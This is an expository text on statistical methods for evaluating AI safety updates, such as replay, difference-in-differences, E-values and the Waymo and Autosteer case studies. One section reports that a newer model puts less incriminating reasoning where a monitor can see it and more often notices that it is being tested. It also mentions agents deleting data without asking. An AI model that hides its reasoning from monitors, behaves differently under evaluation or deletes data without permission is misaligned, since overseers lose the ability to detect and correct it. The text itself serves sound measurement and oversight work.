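WildChat is a poor match for how people use ChatGPT now. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and that 3% contained only a greeting. Overall, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. Forecast errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents than in the others. An outside auditor could use such data to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to confirm a 20% reduction.

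### Comparing two versions on the same conversations

The developer in the running example only needs to know whether the new version fails less often than the old one, not to forecast the production rate. Replaying the same conversations through both versions allows a paired comparison, in which errors that affect both equally may cancel. If the copy of the system doubles every failure rate, the developer will measure 2.0% for the old version and 1.6% for the new one, instead of 1.0% and 0.8%. Both figures are badly wrong as forecasts, but the relative reduction is still 20%.

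OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in this way. OpenAI took 54,218 recorded tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its programming agent, and had both models write the final turn of each. An automated monitor checked these turns for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's, a reduction of 53%.

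This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the models were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 73 to 34 would occur less than once in a thousand times, even if they were never flagged on the same task. The size of the reduction is much less certain, with a 95% interval from about 30% to 69%. To detect a 20% reduction from the same starting rate, OpenAI would have needed about 263,000 tasks per model, or fewer if the models tended to fail on the same tasks.

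It is less clear that the errors cancel. The monitor relied on the reasoning the models write out before they act, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. The monitor may therefore have missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour. This would explain the whole difference only if the monitor's detection rate for Astra was less than half its rate for Sol. That seems unlikely for serious incidents, many of which are visible in what the agent does. However, a detection rate one fifth lower would be enough to explain a 20% reduction.

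Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original recordings. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes awareness a less likely explanation for the difference, although a model could recognize a test without mentioning it.

The simulated tools may also bias the comparison towards one model. The simulator can copy a result from the original transcript if the new model runs the same command, but it has to invent one if the model tries something else. As Williams and colleagues note, the transcript is less useful when the new model takes a very different path. Two versions that differ by one small update will usually take similar paths, so the simulator's errors should cancel out better when comparing them than when comparing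 two generations of a model.

Even so, a developer can't assume that errors will cancel when comparing two simulated rates. Williams and colleagues used this kind of comparison to predict the direction of changes in production rates, and they were right about only eight of the 14 small changes. The production rates also changed with users' requests, so this result doesn't show how well replay would isolate the effect of the model.

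### The missing reaction

Replaying a conversation shows how the new version would have responded, but not how the user would have reacted. Suppose a user asks how many painkillers they can take in a day. The old version gives a number, and the user thanks it and leaves. In a replay, the new version asks whether the user takes any other medicines, and the grader approves, but no user is there to answer. The user might have mentioned a blood thinner and received safer advice, or might have lost patience and found a number on a forum. The user's thanks in the log was a reply to the old response, so the developer can't treat it as a reaction to the new one.

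Some failures become visible only through the user's reaction, which the first step of replay deletes. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, and the macro deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the macro and reported that all their data had gone. Sheahan also found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour.

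A replayed conversation may also contain earlier responses that the new version would not have written. If an update makes the model ask about other medicines at the start, some users will never reach a dangerous question. A replay that begins at that question doesn't measure this benefit.

Developers can have a language model play the user and continue the conversation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. OpenAI uses simulated users to test how its models handle conversations about mental health and self-harm, but it deliberately makes these users difficult. Simulated users would have to react to both versions of a model as real people do for a developer to estimate the effect of a small update, and the developer can check this only against real people's reactions.

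### Estimating a new policy's effect from logs

Statisticians faced a similar problem long before chatbots. They call any rule for choosing an action in a given situation a policy. They want to know how a new policy would have performed, using only records made under an old one. Williams and colleagues cite 2013 work by Léon Bottou and colleagues on such questions in online advertising.

The classical solution gives each recorded outcome a new weight. Let π<sub>old</sub>(*a*|*x*) be the probability that the old policy chooses action *a* in situation *x*, let π<sub>new</sub>(*a*|*x*) be the same for the new policy, and let *y* be the recorded outcome. Then

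estimated outcome under the new policy = average of *y* × π<sub>new</sub>(*a*|*x*) / π<sub>old</sub>(*a*|*x*)

Actions that the new policy would choose more often count for more, and the others count for less.

For example, suppose a service answers 90% of questions about medicines directly and refers the other 10%, chosen at random, to a pharmacist. Out of 1,000 questions, 27 of the 900 direct answers and one of the 100 referrals lead to a report of harm, a rate of 2.8%. The developer wants to know what the rate would be if the service referred half the questions. Each direct answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each referral a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted total is 27 × 0.56 + 1 × 5, or about 20 reports, which gives a rate of 2.0%.

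Unlike replay, this calculation uses what happened to real users. But a quarter of the estimate comes from a single incident. The developer must also know the old policy's probabilities, and the old policy must sometimes have taken every action that the new one might take. If employees had decided whom to refer, they might have picked the riskiest cases, which would confound the estimate. The new policy must also not change what users ask. If frequent referrals made people stop asking about medicines, the old log would not contain that effect.

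The method works when the model chooses among a few actions, such as answering, refusing or passing the conversation to another model. It rarely works for whole responses, because the weight of a response is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the new version gives each token in a 300-token response a probability 1% higher than the old version did, the response gets a weight of about 20. If each probability is 10% higher, the weight is about 2.6 trillion, and a handful of such responses would determine the entire estimate.

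Replay avoids these weights by generating the new version's responses and using the grader's verdict on each one to predict its outcome. This is enough when the outcome is a property of the response itself, such as whether it contains instructions for self-harm. To learn whether people follow the advice, rephrase their requests or come to harm, the developer has to give the new version to real users.

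## Before-and-after comparisons and staggered releases

The simplest way to see how an update performs with real users is to release it to everyone and compare the rate of undesired responses before and after. Suppose a developer grades a large random sample of responses each month and finds that 1.0% were undesired in March, under the old version, and 0.8% in April, under the new one. A before-and-after comparison attributes the whole difference to the update, which is valid only if the rate would otherwise have stayed at 1.0%.

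Several other things could have lowered it:

- Different people may be using the service. Students leave for the holidays, or a large company signs up and its employees ask mostly routine questions.
- People may report problems less often. A developer who counts complaints will see fewer of them after moving the complaint button into a menu.
- The tools that detect undesired responses may have changed, for example because a provider updated the model that does the grading.
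- The developer may have changed something else in the same month, such as a filter or the instructions.

Many of these problems can occur in one study. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) used a website's logs to test whether rewriting its pages brought in more visitors from ChatGPT. Traffic from ChatGPT was already growing before the rewrite, and in mid-March a new filter for automated visitors changed what the logs recorded. The study could date the rewrite only to around January 2026. The site had also used four tactics together, so nobody could tell which of them worked.

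A before-and-after comparison can also exaggerate an update's benefit when a bad month prompted the update. Monthly rates of undesired responses vary partly by chance, and developers are most likely to act after a high one. The next month will usually be better even if they do nothing, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose the rate averages 0.8% and varies independently from month to month, with a standard deviation of 0.12 percentage points. The worst of twelve months will be about 1.0% on average, and the month after it about 0.8%. A useless update released after the worst month would therefore appear to cut undesired responses by a fifth. Comparing the month after the update with the whole previous year, instead of with the month before it alone, removes most of this error.

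### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series uses many measurements from before the update to estimate where the rate was already heading. The usual regression is

*Y*<sub>*t*</sub> = β₀ + β₁*T*<sub>*t*</sub> + β₂*D*<sub>*t*</sub> + β₃*P*<sub>*t*</sub> + ε<sub>*t*</sub>

Here *Y*<sub>*t*</sub> is the rate in month *t*, and *T* counts the months since the data began, so β₁ is the trend under the old version. *D* is 0 before the update and 1 afterwards, so β₂ is the immediate jump in the rate. *P* counts the months since the update, so β₃ is the change in the trend, and ε is random variation.

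Suppose the rate had been falling by 0.02 percentage points a month because users were learning to write clearer requests. It averaged 1.0% over the six months before the update and 0.8% over the six months after it. The midpoints of the two periods are six months apart, so the old trend alone would have lowered the average by 0.12 points. The update would then account for the remaining 0.08 points, less than half of the 0.2-point drop.

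This calculation assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else affected the outcome at the same time. The developer can check this by fitting the regression again as if the update had come out in various earlier months. If these placebo dates often produce jumps as large as the real one, the jump is not good evidence that the update had an effect. Alongside a more conventional test, the website study reported a placebo test with a *p*-value of 0.16, meaning that roughly one placebo date in six would show a jump that large. The developer can also look at an outcome that the update should not affect. If medical and programming errors fall equally after an update to medical advice, something else probably caused both drops.

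Placebo dates do not help when another event falls on the same day as the update. OpenAI's production figures for sensitive conversations have this problem, because the company added other safeguards at around the time it retrained the model. Even a straight trend before the update would not let us separate the effect of retraining from the effect of the other safeguards.

Neighbouring months also tend to resemble each other, which statisticians call autocorrelation. If each month's deviation from the trend has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous month's, 24 months carry about as much information as eight independent ones, and ordinary regression gives error bars that are too narrow. *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025) used ordinary regression on 175 features of headlines and two release dates, 350 models in all. It lists not correcting for autocorrelation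 as a limitation. Even with correct error bars, about 17 of the 350 models would show a significant jump at the 5% level if neither release had changed anything.

### Comparing places with and without the update

Users who did not get the update can show what would have happened without it. For example, the developer might release the update in some countries and keep the old version in others.

| Countries | Before | After | Change |
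|---|---|---|---|
| Update released | 1.0% | 0.8% | −0.2 points |
| Update not released | 1.0% | 0.9% | −0.1 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.1 points |

The rate fell from 1.0% to 0.8% in the group that received the update, but it also fell by 0.1 points where nobody received it, perhaps because of a change in the news or in what people were asking. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second fall from the first, which leaves 0.1 points as the estimated effect of the update. Without the update, the rate in the first group would have been about 0.9%, so the relative reduction is about 11%, not 20%.

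With more countries and months, the calculation becomes a regression:

*Y*<sub>*gt*</sub> = α<sub>*g*</sub> + γ<sub>*t*</sub> + δ*D*<sub>*gt*</sub> + ε<sub>*gt*</sub>

The constant α<sub>*g*</sub> for each country *g* accounts for permanent differences between countries, such as a population that asks riskier questions. The constant γ<sub>*t*</sub> for each month *t* accounts for anything that affects all countries equally that month. *D*<sub>*gt*</sub> is 1 when country *g* has the update in month *t* and 0 otherwise, and δ is the estimated effect. This method does not require the groups to start at the same rate, whereas a plain comparison of two groups does.

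This regression assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the update, the rate in both groups would have changed by the same amount. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) used a version of it to compare monthly posts in several kinds of online community, and checked the assumption by testing whether the groups were already diverging at placebo dates before the launch. Passing such a test makes the assumption more plausible, but two groups that followed the same trend for a year can still diverge in the month of the release for unrelated reasons.

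Trends can also be parallel on one scale and not on another. Suppose the rate falls from 1.0% to 0.8% where the update came out and from 0.5% to 0.4% elsewhere. The first group improved by 0.1 percentage points more, but both rates fell by 20% in relative terms, so on that scale the estimated effect is zero. The Reddit study used logarithms to compare relative changes. A developer should choose the scale before seeing the result, preferably the one on which past trends were closest to parallel.

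Subtracting one group's change from the other's adds noise to the estimate. To detect the 0.1-point effect in the table with 80% power, the developer would need about 288,000 graded responses per group in each period, compared with 35,000 per version for the original 0.2 points. More responses would not reduce the error from events that affect only one group. If each group's rate typically drifts by 0.05 points between periods for local reasons, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.07 points even with unlimited responses, which is too large to detect a 0.1-point effect reliably. The developer would then need data from more countries or more months.

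The update must also not affect the comparison group. If people in the first group share safer prompts online, outcomes in the comparison group may improve too, and the method will understate the benefit. The website study warned of this bias, because its rewritten pages could have made ChatGPT more likely to cite the rest of the site.

### Staggered releases and synthetic controls

Companies often release an update to one region after another, which gives the developer several chances to see the same effect. If the rate drops in January in the first region, in February in the second and in March in the third, each time just after the release, a single outside event is an unlikely explanation. The developer still has to consider why the regions came in that order. If the company started where complaints were worst, the rate there may have fallen because of regression to the mean rather than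 the update. Choosing the order at random would prevent this bias.

Staggered releases can mislead when the effect grows over time. Suppose the update lowers the rate by 0.1 points in its first month and by 0.2 in its second, as users get used to it. Region A gets it in January and region B in February. From January to February, the rate falls by 0.1 points in B because the update has arrived, and by 0.1 points in A because the update is working better. Using A as the comparison for B would make the effect in B look like zero. The simple regression makes some such comparisons. More recent methods avoid them by comparing each region only with regions that do not yet have the update.

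When everyone receives a change at once, researchers have to find a comparison elsewhere. *Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities* (2026) studied how counsellors behaved after a Chinese platform introduced an AI agent for all of them. It matched them with similar counsellors on another platform that had not deployed AI, and separately compared the same counsellors' activity in different years. Trends specific to the other platform could distort the first comparison, and events specific to one year could distort the second, so agreement between them would be more convincing than either alone.

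Sometimes no single country resembles the one that received the update. The synthetic control method combines several into a weighted average that does. If country 1 has the update and the others do not, the estimated effect in month *t* is

*Y*<sub>1*t*</sub> − Σ *w*<sub>*j*</sub>*Y*<sub>*jt*</sub>

where the sum runs over the other countries. Their weights *w*<sub>*j*</sub> cannot be negative and must add up to one, and the developer chooses them so that the average follows country 1 as closely as possible before the release. For example, if country 1 had a rate of 1.0% and two others had 1.2% and 0.9%, weights of one third and two thirds would match it. If those two later fell to 1.05% and 0.825%, their weighted average would be 0.9%. A rate of 0.8% in country 1 would then again leave 0.1 points for the update. In practice, the weights have to match many months, since two countries can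 match any one month by luck.

This method assumes that an average that matched the updated country before the release would have kept matching it afterwards without the update. A poor match in the earlier months makes the estimate less trustworthy. The developer can test the result by pretending that each of the other countries received the update, building a synthetic control for it and measuring the gap. If many of these gaps are as large as the real one, the method cannot distinguish the update's effect from ordinary variation. With 19 comparison countries, the updated country would have the largest of the 20 gaps by chance 5% of the time, so this check can only just reach the usual 5% significance threshold.

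### Studies of AI products

A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no published study that used one of these designs to evaluate a safeguard on a deployed language model. The closest study, *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (2026), examined a change to the search page meant to discourage searches for this material and direct people to help. It used difference-in-differences to compare languages that had received the change with those that had not. It also applied interrupted time series to helpline traffic, which is closer to real benefit than clicks are. The Canadian helpline data included everyone who reached the service, whether or not they came from Google, which would make an effect of the search page harder to detect.

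*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) shows that the release of an AI product can work as an experiment of this kind. A petition website launched a writing tool in the United States, Great Britain and Canada, and the researchers used Australia as the comparison because its earlier trends were similar enough. The study found that the tool changed what people wrote but not how their petitions fared. If the researchers had measured only the text, they could have mistaken a change in a surrogate for a benefit. Relying on Australia alone is a weakness, because an event that affected only Australia would look like an effect of the tool in the other three countries.

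*Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of chatbot safety, has a simpler design. It recorded participants' conversations for a week and in the second week showed them warnings about potentially concerning responses. Comparing each person's first week with their second removes the effect of permanent differences between people. But people may also change because they know they are being recorded, or because the first survey made them think about the risks of AI. A second group that went through both weeks without warnings would show how much of the change came from taking part.

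Chatbot developers have the data for better studies. If OpenAI had released its October 2025 update in half of its markets a month before the others, it could have subtracted the change in the markets without the update from the change in the markets with it. It would have had to introduce its other safeguards everywhere at the same time, or else study the combined effect of the update and those safeguards.

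### Waymo's robotaxis

Automated driving has produced much more evidence of this kind. Waymo operates driverless taxis in several American cities. Nobody assigns trips at random to Waymo or to human drivers, so researchers compare Waymo's crashes per mile with those of people who drive in the same places. This compares groups rather than periods, but like a before-and-after comparison, it depends on how well the benchmark approximates the counterfactual, which here is a typical person driving the same miles.

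*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and sorts crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). An earlier paper, covering 7.1 million miles, found that Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% below the human rate, and its rate of crashes recorded by the police was 55% below.

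Waymo uses these papers' methods on its safety website to extend their results to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. The human benchmark comes from police records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Crash rates are higher in dense neighbourhoods, so Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for time of day in the same way because the mileage estimates are annual averages.

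Waymo and human drivers also report crashes differently. American companies had to report any contact that caused or might have caused damage, while people often settle minor crashes without calling the police. The website cites an official estimate that the police never hear of 60% of crashes with property damage and 32% of those with injuries. It therefore focuses on injuries and airbag deployments, and raises the human injury rate by almost half to account for the missing 32%.

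The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organization, provides an independent check. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which has not yet passed peer review, compares about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans. To handle the reporting problem, the researchers read the description of each automated crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which raises Waymo's crash rate. The table shows their results and Waymo's own, in crashes per million miles.

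| Source | Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | Reportable to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Waymo | Injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Waymo | Airbag deployment | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. The 68% reduction in reportable crashes has a 95% interval of 60% to 75%, even though it is based on only 64 Waymo crashes. Waymo's injury rate implies about 180 injury crashes, compared with more than 1,000 for human drivers over the same distance. Random error in the smaller count would give an interval of about 79% to 85% for the reduction in injury crashes.

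The choice of benchmark matters more. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while an independent study by Teoh and colleagues found 1.27, about a fifth as many. The study's figure includes Oakland and other surrounding areas and isn't corrected for unreported crashes. That correction explains a factor of about 1.5, and differences in area, weighting and years account for the remaining factor of more than three. The rate for Waymo's cars in the city also differs, at 0.67 on Waymo's website and 0.31 in the study. The estimated reduction is still large in both, at 90% from Waymo's figures and 76% from the study's.

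Such disagreements would have been enough to obscure a smaller effect. Suppose a car had 20% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A researcher who did not correct for unreported crashes would underestimate the human rate by 32% and conclude that the car was 18% more dangerous.

Results also varied between cities. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below it in Los Angeles and 35% below it in San Francisco, but 3% above it in Austin, where Waymo had only two reportable crashes. The study could not show an improvement for crashes involving cyclists, because there were only three.

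Teoh and colleagues acknowledged that about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Counting crashes of unknown severity as injury crashes, 15 of the 33 occupied cars were in injury crashes, compared with six of the 31 empty ones. If the empty cars had carried passengers and had the same share of injury crashes as the occupied ones, the reduction would have been about 66% instead of 75%, so the empty cars account for a modest part of the effect.

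Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. The benchmark is right for measuring how Waymo changes current road safety, but it does not show how Waymo compares with a careful, sober driver. The results also apply only to Waymo, since other operators publish little or no mileage data.

Insurance claims, a check that does not depend on police records, also show substantial reductions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types without using mileage. If intersection crashes fall by a larger percentage than crashes overall, their share of all crashes must fall, and the paper found that it did. This method does not measure how often the cars crash, but it supports the finding about which crashes they avoid.

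These studies compare Waymo with human drivers. Comparing one version of its software with the last would be closer to measuring the effect of an incremental update. In the independent study, Waymo's rate of reportable crashes fell by a third between 2023 and 2024, from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles, while the human rate hardly changed. Better software may explain the fall, but the rates are based on 16 crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, and random error alone makes them compatible with anything from a 62% fall to a 19% rise. Waymo also drove a much larger share of its miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, so the mix of roads differed between the two years.

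### Incident reports as data

Companies filed the crash reports in the independent study under a 2021 order from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which uses the reports to find defects. Researchers have to do a lot of cleaning before they can calculate rates from them. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 records, but these covered only 977 separate incidents because companies and their contractors had often described the same crash more than once. The researchers then removed incidents on private property, those in which a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. They judged 78% of the remaining 736 too minor for a reasonable person to report.

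The researchers' judgments were subjective, but they could compare them with signs of police involvement in the records. Those signs appeared in 16% of the cases they had judged not reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the reportable ones. The method takes a lot of time, and they consider it unsustainable as the number of robotaxis grows.

In June 2025, NHTSA raised its threshold for reporting crashes, bringing it closer to the one police use. The raw number of reports will drop after that month even if driving stays the same. A chatbot company would cause the same kind of drop if it started counting only complaints about serious harm as incidents.

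Errors in the denominator can be just as misleading. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of human crashes in Phoenix fell slightly, but the crash rate rose by 22% because the official estimate of miles driven dropped by almost a fifth. In San Francisco, estimated mileage rose by 28% and the crash rate fell by a quarter. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in the data or a change in how the states report mileage. Their tests showed that these shifts did not affect their conclusions about Waymo, but either shift is large enough to hide or imitate a 20% improvement.

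They recommend one record per crash, standard severity categories, and mandatory mileage reports broken down by month, place and type of operation. A chatbot developer could keep similar records by merging duplicate complaints, keeping incident definitions fixed, and logging which version produced each response and the total number of responses.

### Missing mileage in the Autosteer claim

Autosteer, part of Tesla's Autopilot system, helps drivers steer. In January 2017, at the end of an investigation into a fatal crash, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) announced that crashes in which an airbag deployed had become almost 40% less common after Tesla installed Autosteer. Newspapers reported the announcement widely. NHTSA had compared crashes per mile before and after installation, but it did not publish the crash counts or the mileage.

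Quality Control Systems, a Maryland company that declared no financial interest in Tesla or its competitors, sued for the data and obtained them in November 2018. It published its reanalysis as *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). For the whole fleet, NHTSA had counted 86 crashes in 64.8 million miles before installation (1.33 per million) and 192 crashes in 235.9 million miles afterwards (0.81 per million), a 39% reduction in the crash rate.

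NHTSA did not know when Tesla had installed Autosteer in most of the cars. The table groups the cars by what information the data included about them.

| Mileage at installation | Cars | Crashes before | Million miles before | Crashes after | Million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Between two readings | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Below a known reading | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
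| No reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |

In the third group, NHTSA counted 15 crashes before installation but no miles. In the second group, it left out about 59 million miles driven between the last reading before installation and the first one after it, which was 2.6 times the mileage it counted before installation. Leaving out miles makes a crash rate look too high, and here it mostly inflated the rate before installation.

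The fleet's crash rate fell by 51% if all 59 million miles came after installation, but rose by 17% if they all came before. The data could not support any particular figure, especially since this range does not account for the missing miles in the third group.

The 5,714 cars with complete mileage had 0.76 crashes per million miles before Autosteer installation and 1.21 afterwards, an increase of 59%. Bishop (2019), in the system safety mailing list post *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW*, gave margins of 0.13 and 0.15 for these rates. The difference is about 2.3 standard errors, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But this doesn't show that Autosteer causes crashes. Cars wrecked beyond repair before Tesla released Autosteer could never receive it, so the comparison omits some earlier crashes and understates the earlier rate. Quality Control Systems also found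 that cars with more miles appeared less likely to crash, the opposite of what one would expect, and questioned whether even the complete data were reliable.

Other changes made the comparison harder to interpret. Tesla had introduced automatic emergency braking and collision warnings before Autosteer, so some of the earlier miles lacked those features but all of the later ones had them. Quality Control Systems pointed out that the same models without Autopilot would have made a natural control group, but NHTSA had not asked Tesla for data on them. With that data, NHTSA could have used a difference-in-differences study to subtract the effects of changes in weather, traffic and shared features, although owners who paid for Autopilot may have driven differently.

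NHTSA later described its assessment as cursory. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, thought that an overworked agency had made a rough calculation that others took too seriously (Claims Journal, 2019). A study of insurance records found 13% fewer collision claims for Tesla cars with Autopilot enabled, but no significant change in injury claims. An effect of that size is more plausible than 40%, but much harder to separate from the habits of people who choose the feature.

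Missing data can just as easily create a false gain for a chatbot. Suppose the true rate of undesired responses is 0.8% both before and after an update, but the developer lost a fifth of the conversation logs from the earlier period and kept every incident report. Dividing all the earlier incidents by the remaining 80% of conversations gives a rate of 1.0%, so the update appears to have cut the rate by 20%.

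## How much hidden bias to allow for

A developer who compares users or periods without random assignment can adjust for recorded differences, such as country or topic, but not for unrecorded ones. The developer can still calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to produce the result, and can use comparisons whose correct answer is known to estimate how much such factors usually distort results.

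### Could a hidden factor explain the whole result?

Suppose a useless update goes to new customers first, and new customers tend to have shorter conversations, in which failures are rarer. Conversation length is then a confounder, and two ratios describe its strength. Let *a* be how many times as common long conversations are under the old version as under the new one, and let *b* be how many times as likely a failure is in a long conversation as in a short one. Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele proved in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) that a confounder can distort the observed ratio by a factor of at most

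*B* = *ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1)

The E-value is the smallest strength that would be enough if *a* and *b* were equal. Setting both to *E* and solving *E*² / (2*E* − 1) = *RR* gives

E-value = *RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1))

where *RR* is the observed risk ratio, the rate in one group divided by the rate in the other. If the ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it first. In the running example, 0.8 becomes 1.25, and the E-value is 1.25 + √(1.25 × 0.25), or about 1.8. A factor 1.8 times as common under the old version that made failures 1.8 times as likely could therefore explain the whole gain. One that was only 1.5 times as common would have to make failures 2.5 times as likely. For a tenfold effect, the size that Glasziou and colleagues accept without a trial, the E-value is 10 + √90, or about 19.5. A developer would probably have noticed a factor that strong.

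Even less hidden bias could make the result nonsignificant. With 35,000 responses per version, the 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.68 to 0.94. Applying the formula to 0.94, the limit closer to no effect, gives an E-value of about 1.3. The G-value, which *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (2023) describes as an alternative, is the distance from no effect to the nearer confidence limit. Here it is 0.06 percentage points, so any larger bias in the update's favour could account for the statistical significance.

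The E-value describes the worst case for a factor of a given strength. If all conversations under the old version and 55% under the new one were long, and long conversations failed 1.8 times as often as short ones, an update with no effect would appear to cut failures by 20%. If the shares were 40% and 22%, both ratios would still be about 1.8, but the apparent cut would be only 11%. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (2023) criticizes some E-value analyses for assuming that the factor is present in everyone in one group and that its two ratios are equal. It also objects that E-values cannot handle complex combinations of many factors. Ding and VanderWeele's bound covers several factors, but *a* and *b* then describe the factors' combined strength, which is hard to judge.

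The E-value depends only on the observed ratio, so a careless comparison and a careful one that both find 0.8 get the same E-value of 1.8, although the careful one leaves fewer hidden factors to worry about. The E-value also doesn't account for other errors, such as missing logs or a change in the grader. Researchers nevertheless tend to treat it as a score for how robust a finding is. *Association between the serum uric acid-to-creatinine ratio index*, a study of a dangerous complication of pregnancy, reports an E-value of 1.73 and calls its finding "moderately robust". Whether 1.73 is high depends on which factors the researchers didn't measure and how strong those factors are likely to be.

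In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) defend the method but concede that researchers sometimes misuse it. They point out that the usual alternative is worse. In a sample of 69 comparable papers without E-values, 52 did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all.

The analyst has to judge how strong the hidden factors are, because the data alone can't show it. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) gives Arvid Sjölander's bounds, which assume nothing about the strength of these factors. If half of the conversations in the running example used each version, these bounds would put the true risk ratio between 0.008 and 101.

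### Outcomes that the update cannot affect

A negative control is an outcome that the intervention can't affect but that is probably subject to the same biases as the outcome of interest. For an update to medical advice, programming errors could be a negative control.

Medical researchers also use negative controls to look for hidden bias. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results of RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that tried to reproduce drug trials from American insurance records. One comparison was between two drugs that prevent blood clots, neither of which should affect pneumonia. Although the researchers matched patients on more than 100 characteristics, patients on one drug still appeared 17% less likely to be hospitalized with pneumonia (95% interval 5% to 27%). This false effect is almost as large as the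 gain in the running example. The project had 35 control outcomes, some with a known effect instead of none, and 83% came out as expected.

A set of negative controls can also show how much to widen an interval, a method called empirical calibration. The analyst takes the logarithm of each control's risk ratio, so that no effect becomes zero and a value of 0.10 means a difference of about 10%. The average of these values, μ, estimates the bias that the comparisons have in common. Their standard deviation, τ, after subtracting the spread that chance would produce, shows how much the bias varies from one outcome to the next. The corrected estimate and its standard error are then

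corrected log ratio = observed log ratio − μ

total standard error = √(σ² + τ²)

where σ is the ordinary standard error from random variation.

Wang and Schneeweiss list 17 control outcomes for which they expected no difference. A rough calculation from their results gives a μ near zero and a τ of about 0.10. τ falls to about 0.06 if we exclude two bleeding outcomes on which the drugs may really have differed in these patients.

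This method works only if the controls have the same biases as the main outcome. If users stop reporting bad medical advice because the complaint button has moved, a control that counts programming errors found by automated tests will not reveal that bias. The update must also not affect the controls, which is hard to guarantee after retraining because retraining can change the model's answers on any subject. New users' first messages are a safer control because the model has not yet answered them. If new users of one version ask about medicines more often in these messages, the groups differed before either version could have affected them.

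### Comparing non-randomized estimates with trials

Researchers can measure hidden bias more directly when a trial has already answered the same question. RCT-DUPLICATE used target trial emulation, in which analysts write down the trial they would like to run and follow its rules as closely as possible using existing records. The rules specify who is eligible, which treatments to compare, when follow-up starts and which outcome to measure. The researchers chose 32 trials because insurance records seemed able to reproduce them, and registered each plan before analysing outcomes.

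| Measure of agreement | All 32 trials | 16 close emulations | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between trial and database estimates | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion about significance, fully or partly | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate within the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

An emulation counted as close if the records contained good equivalents of the treatments and outcomes and the trial had none of several features that are hard to imitate. One such feature was starting treatment in hospital, where insurance records do not show which drugs patients receive. Wang and Schneeweiss divided the emulations this way after seeing the results, so the better agreement of the close emulations is only suggestive.

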